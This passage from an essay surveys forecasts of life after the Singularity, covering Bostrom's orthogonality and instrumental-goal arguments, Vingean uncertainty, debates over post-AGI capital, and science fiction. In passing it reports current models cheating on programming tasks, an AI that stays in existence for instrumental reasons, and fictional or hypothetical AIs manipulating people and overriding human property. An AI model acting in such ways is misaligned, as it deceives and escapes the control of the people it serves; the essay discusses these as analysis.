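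He reasoned that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values. Its creators could choose those values, or might become the superintelligence themselves. It would then keep its values, because greater intelligence alone does not make a mind revolt against its basic aims. Each set of values that influential people might plausibly hold at the time therefore defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those values favour. The world will probably settle into one of these attractors, and the tracks are the courses of events that lead to them. *Attractors and Values*, an early statement of the idea, gives the example of two religions, where the attractors are world dominion by one or the other. Once a civilisation has started along a track, only a major outside event is likely to divert it.

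The hypothesis would let a forecaster base her predictions on what particular people want, instead of trying to imagine the workings of an unimaginable mind. If the founders of the leading laboratory all wanted the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, she would predict a universe arranged for pleasure, though she might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter that would be. Bostrom acknowledged this difficulty and distinguished it from the problem of knowing what living in that universe would feel like.

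A more serious difficulty is that the machine may not have the values its builders intended. In 1998 Bostrom thought this would happen only if somebody made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

Bostrom (2012) later argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He added that a machine with a very simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to create than one with values like ours. If so, giving a machine complicated values would be a hard engineering problem, and a forecaster could not predict its goals from the designers' intentions alone. Bostrom therefore made this kind of prediction conditional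 on the designers' competence. He thought we might also predict the motives of a mind copied from a human brain, but warned that the copying, or later improvements, could corrupt them.

The 2012 paper also qualified the claim that a superintelligence would keep its basic values. It would usually have reason to protect them, since it is less likely to achieve its present goals if its future self wants something else. But it might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or discard part of a goal that took up too much storage and was unlikely to matter.

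Bostrom's remaining method of prediction does not require knowing the builders' values. He argued that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things along the way, because those things help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to calculate pi and one that wants to cure malaria both have reason to stay in existence. This holds for a wide range of goals, though an agent that wanted only to switch itself off would have little reason to stay in existence.

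### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 2008, ten years after his "Mu", Yudkowsky explained how someone might predict a superior mind. He described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. People now call this balance Vingean uncertainty.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, explains the idea with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would beat most people. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the reference site Arbital,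 adds that as we learn that a program is stronger, we can become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

We can sometimes predict where a series of steps will lead without being able to predict each step. A thought experiment on LessWrong compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You now have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but you would bet on Deep Blue to beat a good amateur and on the amateur to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, you suspect the move has a purpose you missed, whereas you would assume the same move by RandomBlue was a blunder.

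A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the result of the game from its beliefs about the moves. We can't follow all the possible sequences, so we base our belief about the result on our knowledge of how Deep Blue chooses its moves. As with the thirteen futures, it matters how we divide the outcomes, because we give equal odds to the possible next moves but not to the possible final results.

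Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, extended the reasoning about Deep Blue's moves to superintelligence, and offered it as a proof that people cannot accurately predict such a mind's decisions. The argument shows only that people cannot predict all of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. The argument also doesn't exclude someone who has a copy of the program and runs it, which is why Arbital restricts the principle to people working without a machine's help. Yampolskiy himself allowed that statistical predictions could do better than chance. He also cited Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that they could sometimes predict the large-scale behaviour of physical processes even when nobody could predict the details without simulating every step.

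Chess is a favourable example because everyone knows that Deep Blue was built to win. A stranger who did not know whether it was built to win, to lose or to reach pretty positions could not predict from its strength who would be checkmated. LessWrong suggests that we could still learn something about a machine whose purpose we did not know. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the power was for. But we would have to examine the machine to make that guess, and a person forecasting the day after the Singularity has nothing to examine yet.

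### Keeping score

The 1998 discussion, as recorded by Finney and colleagues, ended with a joke. Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and that it would not grow in all directions at nearly the speed of light, which contradicts Bostrom. Some of Porter's answers may well turn out to be correct, so one correct forecast does not show that the forecaster knew anything.

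One way to score a forecast is to calculate log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A lower score is better. If one mind takes control, the forecaster in the table scores 1.32 bits, while someone who claimed to have no idea and gave the four outcomes equal odds scores 2. If human beings stay in charge, she scores 2.32, which is worse than equal odds. If her probabilities are accurate, she will score 1.85 bits on average, but the Singularity would happen only once, and an average can't be judged from a single score. She would have to make many separate forecasts about it, preferably ones that would not all fail for the same reason.

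The forecaster would also have to fix the wording and the list of outcomes beforehand, since otherwise she could later group the outcomes in whatever way made her look best. She needs to say when someone should check the forecast, and that person must be able to apply her wording. For example, "Several rival minds share control" assumes that a scorer can count minds, which might be impossible if they merged and divided as Vinge imagined.

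Finally, scoring a forecast requires a scorer with access to the record. If the fourth outcome in the table occurs, nobody will be left to assign the forecaster's score of 3.32 bits. Suppose one person gives human extinction a probability of 90%, another gives it 0.1%, and only humans keep score. Whenever people are alive to compare the two forecasts, the second will have scored better. The surviving record will therefore favour those who thought extinction unlikely, however great the danger was. Machines that outlived us might keep a fairer record, if they scored the forecasts at all.

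Even a forecaster with an excellent score might be able to tell Anna little about her morning. A spectator can be sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing where each pawn will end up, and Anna's morning is a detail of that sort. Knowing that her call to her mother can't travel faster than light doesn't help, because that limit already applies to every call. A forecast that machines will spread beyond the solar system could come true that morning or long after she has died. Only the track hypothesis could support a prediction about anything as small as a phone call. If the people who build the first superintelligence want family life to continue much as it is now, and they succeed in giving it the same goal, then someone who knew both facts would have reason to expect that there will still be mothers and daughters, with some way to talk to each other.

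## The view that ordinary life would go on

Under the track hypothesis, Anna's phone call depends on what the builders of the first superintelligence want. Most people who expect her morning to be ordinary give reasons that don't involve the builders. In 1998 some of Hanson's commentators argued that the world would slow and obstruct a superhuman mind, or that such a mind would take little interest in our world. Leading figures at AI companies have since described futures in which people still do many of the things they do now, with far better machines. The most detailed dispute about such futures is over who would own what.

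### A surge, and some friction

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He questioned two assumptions in Vinge's paper. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly once machines reached the human level. More pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet made themselves much cleverer. The second was that a superhuman mind would transform everything within days or weeks, which he thought a computer scientist would believe more readily than an economist. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation to change the world. It would have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would mostly have to move at the pace of the organizations it worked through. Firms had used computers for decades before they saw much gain in productivity, because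 they first had to reorganize their work around the machines.

A drug might take ten years to develop, with four spent thinking and six spent on trials, building a factory and waiting for approval. A mind that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about two minutes, but patients would still wait just over six years for the drug. If a project needs *t* years of thought and *w* years of everything else, thinking *s* times faster reduces the total to *w* + *t*/*s* years, which is never less than *w*.

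Some of those six years, though, are spent waiting for someone to read a form or train a technician, and machines that took over the laboratories and the paperwork could shorten them. More accepted that physical changes might come quickly if robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) matured before superintelligence arrived. Even if he is right that change will otherwise be slow, and Anna's next morning is probably ordinary, her life thirty years later might be unrecognisable. He imagined billions of augmented humans, and looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself.

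The first comment in Hanson's collection, apparently by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, was based on an argument from physics. Equations often give an infinite answer when we leave out friction. For example, if someone pushes a frictionless swing in time with its motion, the simplest equation has it going higher for ever. Adding a "resistive term" for friction makes the swing level off, and according to the comment, we can remove any singularity this way. In human affairs, the resistance would come from glitches, power and supply failures, and other people's envy. A small group might pass out of sight, but most of humanity would not take part and would barely notice.

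This argument lacks an estimate of how large the resistance would be. In the equation for the swing, with only a little friction, the swing levels off at a height that would throw the child out of the seat. Whether Anna's life would carry on therefore depends on the size of the resistance. The comment also predicts that those who go ahead will have to defend their supplies against an outraged humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humanity has hardly noticed them.

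### Machines with other things to do

Nielsen doubted that AI would take over everything people care about controlling. His doubt suggests another reason to expect ordinary life to continue, one that does not depend on delay. He remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for President. Very intelligent machines might likewise lack the wish or the ability to run people's lives. Humans and bacteria can each reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on how we define dominance. Nielsen used the term Limited AI for the case where machines come to dominate a niche that people do not occupy. Parts of human life would then continue much as before, and people might even use the machines, as they have used the mould that produces penicillin.

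But two species can live in quite different ways and still need the same land. The Dutch sailors who landed on Mauritius in 1598 lived nothing like dodos, yet within a century the dodos had died out, largely because of the animals that came with the ships. Nielsen suggested that machines might not compete with us for resources. Since any machine needs energy and space, this will be true only if they take these from places we don't use, or in amounts we don't miss. He offered Limited AI as one possibility among several and did not say how likely it was.

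### Three recent versions

The best-known recent description of ordinary life continuing is *The Gentle Singularity* by Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI. Altman announced that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. But he thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families. He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", so he was using the word for a gradual change, without the sharp break that many readers of Vinge expect.

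Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, noted the word "may" in Altman's sentence and how little it would take for the sentence to be true. Altman's examples were people loving their families, expressing their creativity, playing games and swimming in lakes, all of which people did in 1000 BCE. If a farming village of that time and present-day Chicago are not wildly different in the most important ways, almost any future with people in it will also meet that standard. Altman's claim is therefore likely to be true if humanity survives, but we can learn little from it about which future to expect, including what would happen to Anna's telephone or savings.

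The second version comes from *The Day After AGI*, a session the World Economic Forum held in Davos on 20 January 2026 with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work. It could exist without greater-than-human intelligence, so the day after AGI might come well before the Singularity. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, began by admitting that the title was slightly premature. She asked when AGI would arrive, which companies were winning, whether entry-level jobs would disappear, whether America should sell chips to China, and how worried people should be about a malign AI. She also reminded the speakers that they were supposed to be discussing the day after, then asked whether AI would soon be able to improve itself.

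Hassabis spoke briefly about the aftermath in two of his answers. In one, he predicted that new jobs would replace lost ones over the next five years or so, but said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". In the other, he suggested that there might be a world without scarcity, where sharing out the wealth could be easier than working out what gave people's lives meaning. He was optimistic that people would find meaning, because they already do many things for reasons other than money, such as art and extreme sports, and because they would have the stars to explore. So he expected large changes in what people do all day, but assumed they would still want a purpose and would look for it in familiar ways.

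Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is much less sure that things will stay normal. In a lecture he gave in Oxford in May 2026 and published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he asked how to prepare his mind for "living through the singularity" and challenged his listeners to tell him how the world stays normal. He expected machines to take most of the actions in the world, and thought there might be companies run by AIs for AIs, or machine currencies with an exchange rate against human ones. If AI systems began to build their own successors, everything that used to take ten years might take one. For the imaginary drug, faster thinking alone could not achieve that, because the six years of trials and building would also have to be cut to about one.

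Clark also predicted that by December 2028, AI systems will be able to design their successors without human help. In a second list, about his own life, he predicted that in the same month AI will help him make a conceptual breakthrough that changes the course of his life. Although he had said that he found it hard to imagine remaining the same person he is today, this list still describes one man's life in ordinary months. A short story printed after the lecture goes further in assuming that ordinary life continues. A couple put their dying daughter into suspended sleep. Many years later, the machines find a cure and ask for the parents' consent, and the daughter wakes up and laughs at how old they look.

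| | Holds fixed | Lets change |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Love of family, creativity, games and lakes; experts who are still much better than novices | The price of intelligence and energy, jobs, how much one person can get done |
| Hassabis, at the World Economic Forum | The need for purpose; art and sport | Jobs, scarcity, how far from Earth people go |
| Clark | A continuous personal life, the calendar, companies and money of some kind; in the story, family and consent | Who does most of the work, how fast science moves, the size of firms, which illnesses are fatal |

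All three keep human nature much as it is and change the economy around it. This division is reasonable if people are unmodified, because brains change more slowly than prices. But none of the three gives much argument for it, and Altman's picture of abundance depends on "good governance", a condition he mentions only in brackets. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) made a similar division more openly in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. He accepted that AI would become very powerful but described this as a continuum instead of a discrete point, and then asked what lives would be like and where people would find meaning.

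### Would the rich stay rich?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, made the much more definite forecast that existing wealth would fix people's places in society, perhaps permanently. He used "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, and the money that can buy them. He assumed that AI would do nearly all the tasks people are now paid for, better and more cheaply than people do.

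He argued that money is currently bad at buying talent, because rich people often cannot tell who is talented, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would remove these limits, since anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies as they liked. Owners of capital could then get almost anything done, while everyone else would lose their main source of bargaining power, their labour. Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens, because a state whose economy and army ran on AI would no longer need educated workers or a prosperous middle class. He doubted that politics would correct this, since on one historian's account large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, violent revolution, the collapse of states and plague. Even a generous basic income,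 a regular payment to everyone, would leave most people comfortable but unable to affect anything beyond their own circle. He compared the best case to a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He first argued that if everyone has an equally good AI to advise them on investments, everyone will earn the same rate of return. Suppose Anna has €20,000 and her neighbour has €2 million. If Anna's savings double, as the original sentence predicted, her neighbour's do too, and he is still a hundred times richer. Today she could catch up a little by saving from her wages, but in this future she has no wages.

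Alexander's title adapts a saying that he credits to the critic Fredric Jameson. It suggests that L Rudolf L imagined private property surviving while everything around it changed. The post mostly lists ways the forecast could fail. AI might kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that old inequalities faded away. Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that governments would tax great fortunes until they shrank, because voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of growth might not tolerate immortal ones who do nothing. There might be nothing left worth buying except antiques and land on Earth. People might move into simulated worlds, where anyone who wished could be the richest person around.

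His most interesting reply is based on the rate of return. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while her friends who spent theirs have only the next payment. The ratio between a billionaire's wealth and hers is still 40,000 to one, since $1 billion has become $1 trillion. But she has overtaken most of the people she knows, although they all started with no capital. Anyone born later would start much further behind. On these assumptions the great divide would be between generations, so L Rudolf L would be right that when someone started matters enormously but wrong about whom it favours.

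These replies make the forecast less probable without showing that it is confused. Alexander comes closest to calling it incoherent when he raises the possibility that property relations will "lose all meaning". In that case, saying that the old rich still own more than anyone else would be like the remark about the husband of a woman who never married. L Rudolf L can avoid this by making the presupposition part of his forecast. He can predict that private property will exist and that the old rich will hold most of it, which would be false if property disappeared. He also gave a reason to expect private property to continue. He argued that unless a single AI plans the whole economy, many parties will need prices to know what things cost one another, and that even enormous abundance is finite and has to go to someone.

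A forecast with several conditions is often less likely than it sounds. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that people survive, a 0.5 chance that property survives if they do, a 0.5 chance that the present owners then keep theirs, and a 0.4 chance that no government redistributes it. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%. These figures are made up, and real estimates would need to account for how the conditions affect each other, since a government strong enough to protect everybody's property is usually strong enough to tax it.

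### Property without its owners

The argument resumed a year later, after some people in Silicon Valley had begun to worry that they had only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) called the futures in which a few rich people take everything "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty for all. Even in those futures, he thought, nobody need be poor, since Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth and the worst case might therefore be owning a moon in one of his galaxies. One reader, commenting on L Rudolf L's post, objected that this relies on the rich being generous to distant strangers, a habit that may be an accident of present Western culture. The joke about the moon also depends on more of the present surviving than it seems to, since there must still be an identifiable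 owner, a pledge that binds him, and someone who can receive the title.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong essay, accused people who expect their shares to buy galaxies of "imagining the current system, but bigger". Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while someone with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so it could ignore our claims if it wished. If there were many such minds, they might respect one another's property but not ours, much as people don't extend property rights to dogs. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

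This is a strong argument that property needs a protector, but it too concerns whether the forecast is true. It also doesn't rule out that the machines would choose to keep human property rights. *Dos Capital* grants that they would and still finds a problem. If AIs cannot own anything, they will struggle to trade, and the property system may stop working. If they can, they will end up with all the capital, even if they never take anything from anyone. The essay quotes the researcher Jan Kulveit, who mocks people for insisting first that their labour will always be valuable and later that their shares will be.

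This might happen even if people start with 99% of all capital and AIs with 1%. If human wealth grows by 20% a year and the AIs' wealth doubles every year, people will own about 37% after ten years and about 4% after fifteen, although their wealth will have grown fifteenfold. Anna's savings could double several times, with every deed and contract intact, while people's share of all capital fell to almost nothing. L Rudolf L's forecast avoids this outcome only if AIs do not own capital for themselves, or do not earn more on it than human owners do.

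Another reader of L Rudolf L's post objected that it was very strange to expect a stable society while technology advanced exponentially. Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the Gilded Age all thought their systems would last, and they were wrong. This gives some reason to doubt any forecast that a social order will be permanent. But L Rudolf L could answer that newcomers often overturned old elites by offering labour or talent the elites could not do without, and his point was that they would no longer have any such labour or talent to offer.

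That answer depends on human labour becoming nearly worthless, and some economists think this may not happen. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", which means buyers want a person to supply them no matter what machines can do. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers overtook them long ago. If people grew richer and spent much of their extra wealth on such goods, wages might survive, and Anna might keep one of the most ordinary parts of her life.

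### Ordinary life under protection

The best defence of the view that ordinary life would go on came from Alexander himself, in the comments below *On Owning Galaxies*, where he offered it as one of many possible scenarios. AI companies already train their models to follow documents, called specs, that describe how the models should behave. Alexander guessed that future specs would still require an AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some board that can change its instructions, much like the instructions one might give a good remote worker. He did not think there would be much time to change this approach between AI that works like a good remote worker and superintelligence. In his scenario, governments would then ask obedient superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and would receive excellent advice. The new order would grow out of the old one,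 and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because organizing a revolution would be as hard as it is now.

This defence improves on the others because it names a cause. Something far more powerful than us is actively keeping the law, whereas in Nielsen's version the machines are busy elsewhere and in More's the world is too slow to change. More expected change to take decades, but Alexander thought the old order might survive partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Both could be right about different stages, but someone who uses both arguments has to explain why decades of change would not also give voters and rivals time to rewrite the rules.

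Alexander's scenario assumes first that the machines will keep following their specs once they are far more capable than the people who wrote them. One critic replied that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed their instructions. Another pointed out that companies wrote the specs for chatbots. Alexander agreed that no present method is fully reliable, but argued that if humanity survives, someone must have found one that is, and he saw no reason it couldn't be this one. That is a fair reply about worlds in which we survive, but it leaves open how likely survival is.

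A second assumption is that whoever controls the specs will not use them for private ends. Alexander thought a chief executive would find it very hard to do so, because he would have to replace his safety staff with loyal and extremely competent people and then keep the secret for months. Other commenters were less confident, and one suggested that a whole company might act against everyone else, so the chief executive would not need to deceive his own staff.

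Even if the machines obey the law perfectly, the law may not protect what Anna cares about. *On Owning Galaxies* noted that a superintelligence could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away their property. Legislators would have to anticipate such contracts, or ask the machines to help them do so. Laws also protect only some parts of an ordinary life. They can keep Anna's savings in her name, but she may still stop ringing her mother if she finds an artificial companion who is easier to talk to.

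Even the savings would last only as long as the machines obeyed the law and the people in charge didn't change the machines' instructions, much as a nature reserve lasts only while a government maintains it. Anyone who predicts an ordinary morning on these grounds would have to say how long they expect that protection to last, because the ten-thousandth day after the Singularity could be very different from the first.

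## The view that the picture comes from fiction and habits of imagination

Alexander's reason for thinking Anna's morning might be ordinary is that obedient machines would be protecting it. Many people who imagine such a morning have no argument like this. They picture a telephone and a mother because these come to mind easily, or because the futures they have read about contain them. Some critics think the whole day-after picture comes from what novelists need and how people imagine, and that neither is a reason to expect it to come true.

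### The novelist's problem

Early in his career, Vinge tried to sell a story about a human being with greatly enhanced intelligence. John W. Campbell, then the most influential editor in American science fiction, turned it down. Vinge described the rejection in his introduction to a later collection, and Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) quotes Campbell's letter: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge did sell "Bookworm, Run!", in which a computer raises a chimpanzee's intelligence to something like the human level, which readers can follow.

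In the same collection, Vinge wrote that when he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology, he found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, quotes this along with Vinge's advice to other writers to creep up on the Singularity and "hang ten on its edge".

Campbell's objection is partly that authors cannot write down thoughts they are unable to have. An author can still portray a mind that is faster than his own, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes at a glance, and he knew who the murderer was before Holmes did. These advantages help much less with strong superhumanity, where the character would have to think of something the author could not think of in any amount of time.

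A second difficulty is that readers need a character whose wishes they understand and events that happen in some order. So a novelist who thinks all minds will merge within an hour of the Singularity has the same reason to write about a character like Anna as one who thinks little will change. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, the belief that a wall hides the future makes each vision of it as good as any other. If so, people will remember the visions that make good stories.

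### Ways round the problem

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge let his characters miss the event. They enter "bobbles", bubbles in which no time passes, and come out after 2250 to find the Earth's cities empty and in ruins. They argue about where everybody went, and Vinge never settles the question. One clue is how quickly people's interests had been changing. In the early twenty-third century, a group of slightly superhuman people learned to draw antimatter from the Sun and built a time machine. Two years later, another group, a little cleverer, found these projects boring.

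Vinge told the interviewers in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge* that the Singularity seemed to limit what science-fiction writers could do. He said he avoided this limit in his Zones of Thought novels with a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place in such a region, where no computer can pass a certain level. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, he described the book as a look at the universe "if the technological optimists are not right". It has recognisable people in the far future because he had removed the Singularity, so it isn't evidence of whether such people would exist after one.

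At a convention panel reported in io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, the novelist Jo Walton compared writing within this constraint to writing sonnets. She said that Vinge had written excellent fiction that way, but that sonnets are not the only poems worth writing. She thought other writers didn't need to accept the constraint, because the Singularity wasn't going to happen.

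Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a family saga about Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan, continues past the singularity. In a scene that opens Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, a starship's crew sit in a copy of a 300-year-old Amsterdam pub. They are software and could have any surroundings they liked, but readers know what a pub is. Stross also invented Economics 2.0, a posthuman system that replaces money with something based on the traders' desires and experiences. The passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) takes the point of view of the family's cat, which does not trust any of the system's transactions. By the last chapter, *Survivor* (Stross, 2005), humans live between the stars because the solar system is closed to them, in places such as New Japan, a spinning diamond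 cylinder fifty kilometres long.

Vinge called *Accelerando* probably the most courageous walk into the Singularity that anyone had written. He added that Stross had said he was no longer seriously claiming the world would be like the story once it reached the 2070s. Stross was blunter in a comment on the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff Story*. He explained that the story's cat is an AI that has learned that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. The human "survivors" of the final chapter "aren't even themselves", because they are simulations that the AI is running for its own reasons. Readers who thought the chapter showed families carrying on therefore took it to mean the opposite of what Stross intended.

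*Accelerando* persuaded the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker that a writer could set stories after the Singularity, according to Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*. While writing the stories that became *Postsingular* (2007), Rucker asked his blog's readers what life would be like in his setting (*End of Year Question*, 2005). Tiny machines called orphids, each about as smart as a dog, cover every surface on Earth, and people are always connected to a network through the orphids on their heads. Some minds that have evolved in the network may be thousands of times as smart as a person.

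Rucker guessed that people would get used to it. He wrote that technology has changed enormously since Hieronymus Bosch's time, "but we act the same". People would still compete for partners and want to bring up their own children, and a few would own most of the property. This is an argument from biology, and it could be right whether or not it suited his plot. But he also arranged the setting so that there would still be human beings for it to apply to. The orphids could have reproduced without limit, but they "thoughtfully" stop at one or two per square millimetre. The smaller of the new minds are willing to help people with their tasks.

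### The author's own decade

Authors also put their surroundings into their futures without needing to. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) takes place tens of thousands of years from now, but its galactic civilisations communicate by something very like Usenet, the discussion system that he and his colleagues were using. He defended this by saying that faster-than-light links might have about the capacity of the Internet in the 1980s. The World Wide Web spread while he was writing the prequel, which is set thirty thousand years earlier. He had to leave out anything like it, since readers would have wondered why the earlier people had the better network. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he said that science fiction almost always reflects the author's present.

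Fredric Jameson, the critic whose saying Alexander adapted for a title, thought this failure was the most valuable thing about such writing. In *Progress versus Utopia* (1982), he argued that science fiction and utopias keep showing us that we can't imagine a really different future. On his view, we can see where a society's imagination stops by looking at where a utopia's author falls back on the familiar. When someone describes life after the Singularity and gives Anna a savings account, Jameson would take this as information about the limits of our imagination.

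It probably is information about us, but the claim is hard to test. We can easily see the familiar parts of an old utopia, but if an author did imagine something beyond the limits of our society, we might take it for nonsense and count it as another failure. Jameson's claim is also about what we can imagine, and the future may still fall within those limits. In most of medieval Europe, someone who could imagine only monarchies would have forecast the next century fairly well.

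### The charge of religion

Some of Hanson's commentators in 1998 compared the Singularity to a religious belief. The novelist David Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope that knowledge and skill will raise people to the higher state that earlier generations sought through prayer and moral discipline. He said that Marxists, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power had held such hopes before, often along with contempt for contemporary society. Broderick called Vinge's suggestion "profoundly suspect". He wrote that people had heard prophecies of the End Time before, and that it was a pity the dates expected for the Singularity fell so close to those proposed by the superstitious. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division*, referring to the moment when some Christians expect believers to rise into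 heaven.

Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted, was instead criticizing people who refuse to describe the day after. He was worried about the version of the Singularity in which people turn into something unknowable. Discussions of it often ended with someone saying that we cannot predict anything about that world, which he compared to believers saying "It is the Will of God". People who do describe the day after also have religious predecessors. In Elizabeth Stuart Phelps's *The Gates Ajar*, a best-selling American novel of 1868, a bereaved woman learns to expect a heaven with houses, pianos and her dead brother. If religious habits of thought can produce both the picture of Anna's morning and the refusal to picture it, we can't tell which is right by finding such habits.

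Neither Brin nor Broderick used the comparison to reject the Singularity. Broderick wanted more hard thinking about it and less reverence. Brin considered it highly likely because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us. That may show that we need a Singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. His argument is an example of the wishful thinking he had just warned about.

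### Why details persuade

Vivid details can mislead people about probability. Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise. They questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The average estimate for the more detailed scenario was over three times as high (geometric means of 0.47% and 0.14%).

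Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Later researchers disputed what this showed. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that 91% of people made the mistake in the original form, but only 22% did when he asked how many of a hundred such women would fit each description. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible", so many of the students may have sensibly answered a different question.

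These objections are weaker against the Istanbul result. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities, and each saw only one version, so the contrast between the two could not have misled them. But for the same reason, no forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way for relations to collapse that the first group had overlooked. A novel about the Singularity could likewise help by drawing our attention to a possibility we had neglected, even while its details made us overestimate the chance of that exact story.

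Suppose somebody expands the sentence about Anna to ten details: she wakes in her own bed, her mother is alive, the telephone works, and so on. If each detail has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, then the probability that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Each new detail makes the morning easier to picture but cuts its probability by a fifth. For the whole scene to have an even chance, each detail would need a probability of about 0.93.

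Assuming that the details are independent makes the scene look less likely than it probably is. If people still have human bodies, beds and mothers both become much more likely. In the extreme case, where the ten details are either all true or all false, the whole scene has a probability of 0.8. The figure of 0.11 is also only the chance that every detail is true. If the details are independent, the chance that at least seven are true is 88%. A person who says that Anna's morning will be roughly like this, and accepts that some of it will be wrong, can therefore be much more likely to be right than 0.11 suggests. But she has to say which seven details would be enough, or she could count almost any morning as a success.

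### How much people expect to change

The day-after picture usually keeps Anna as she is and changes what she owns. A second line of research suggests that people make this mistake about themselves even in ordinary times. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, 7,519 of them filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life.

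Poor memory might have exaggerated the changes people remembered, so the researchers compared them with a separate survey that had measured 3,808 American adults twice, about a decade apart. The changes in that survey were close to the ones people remembered and larger than the ones people predicted. In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

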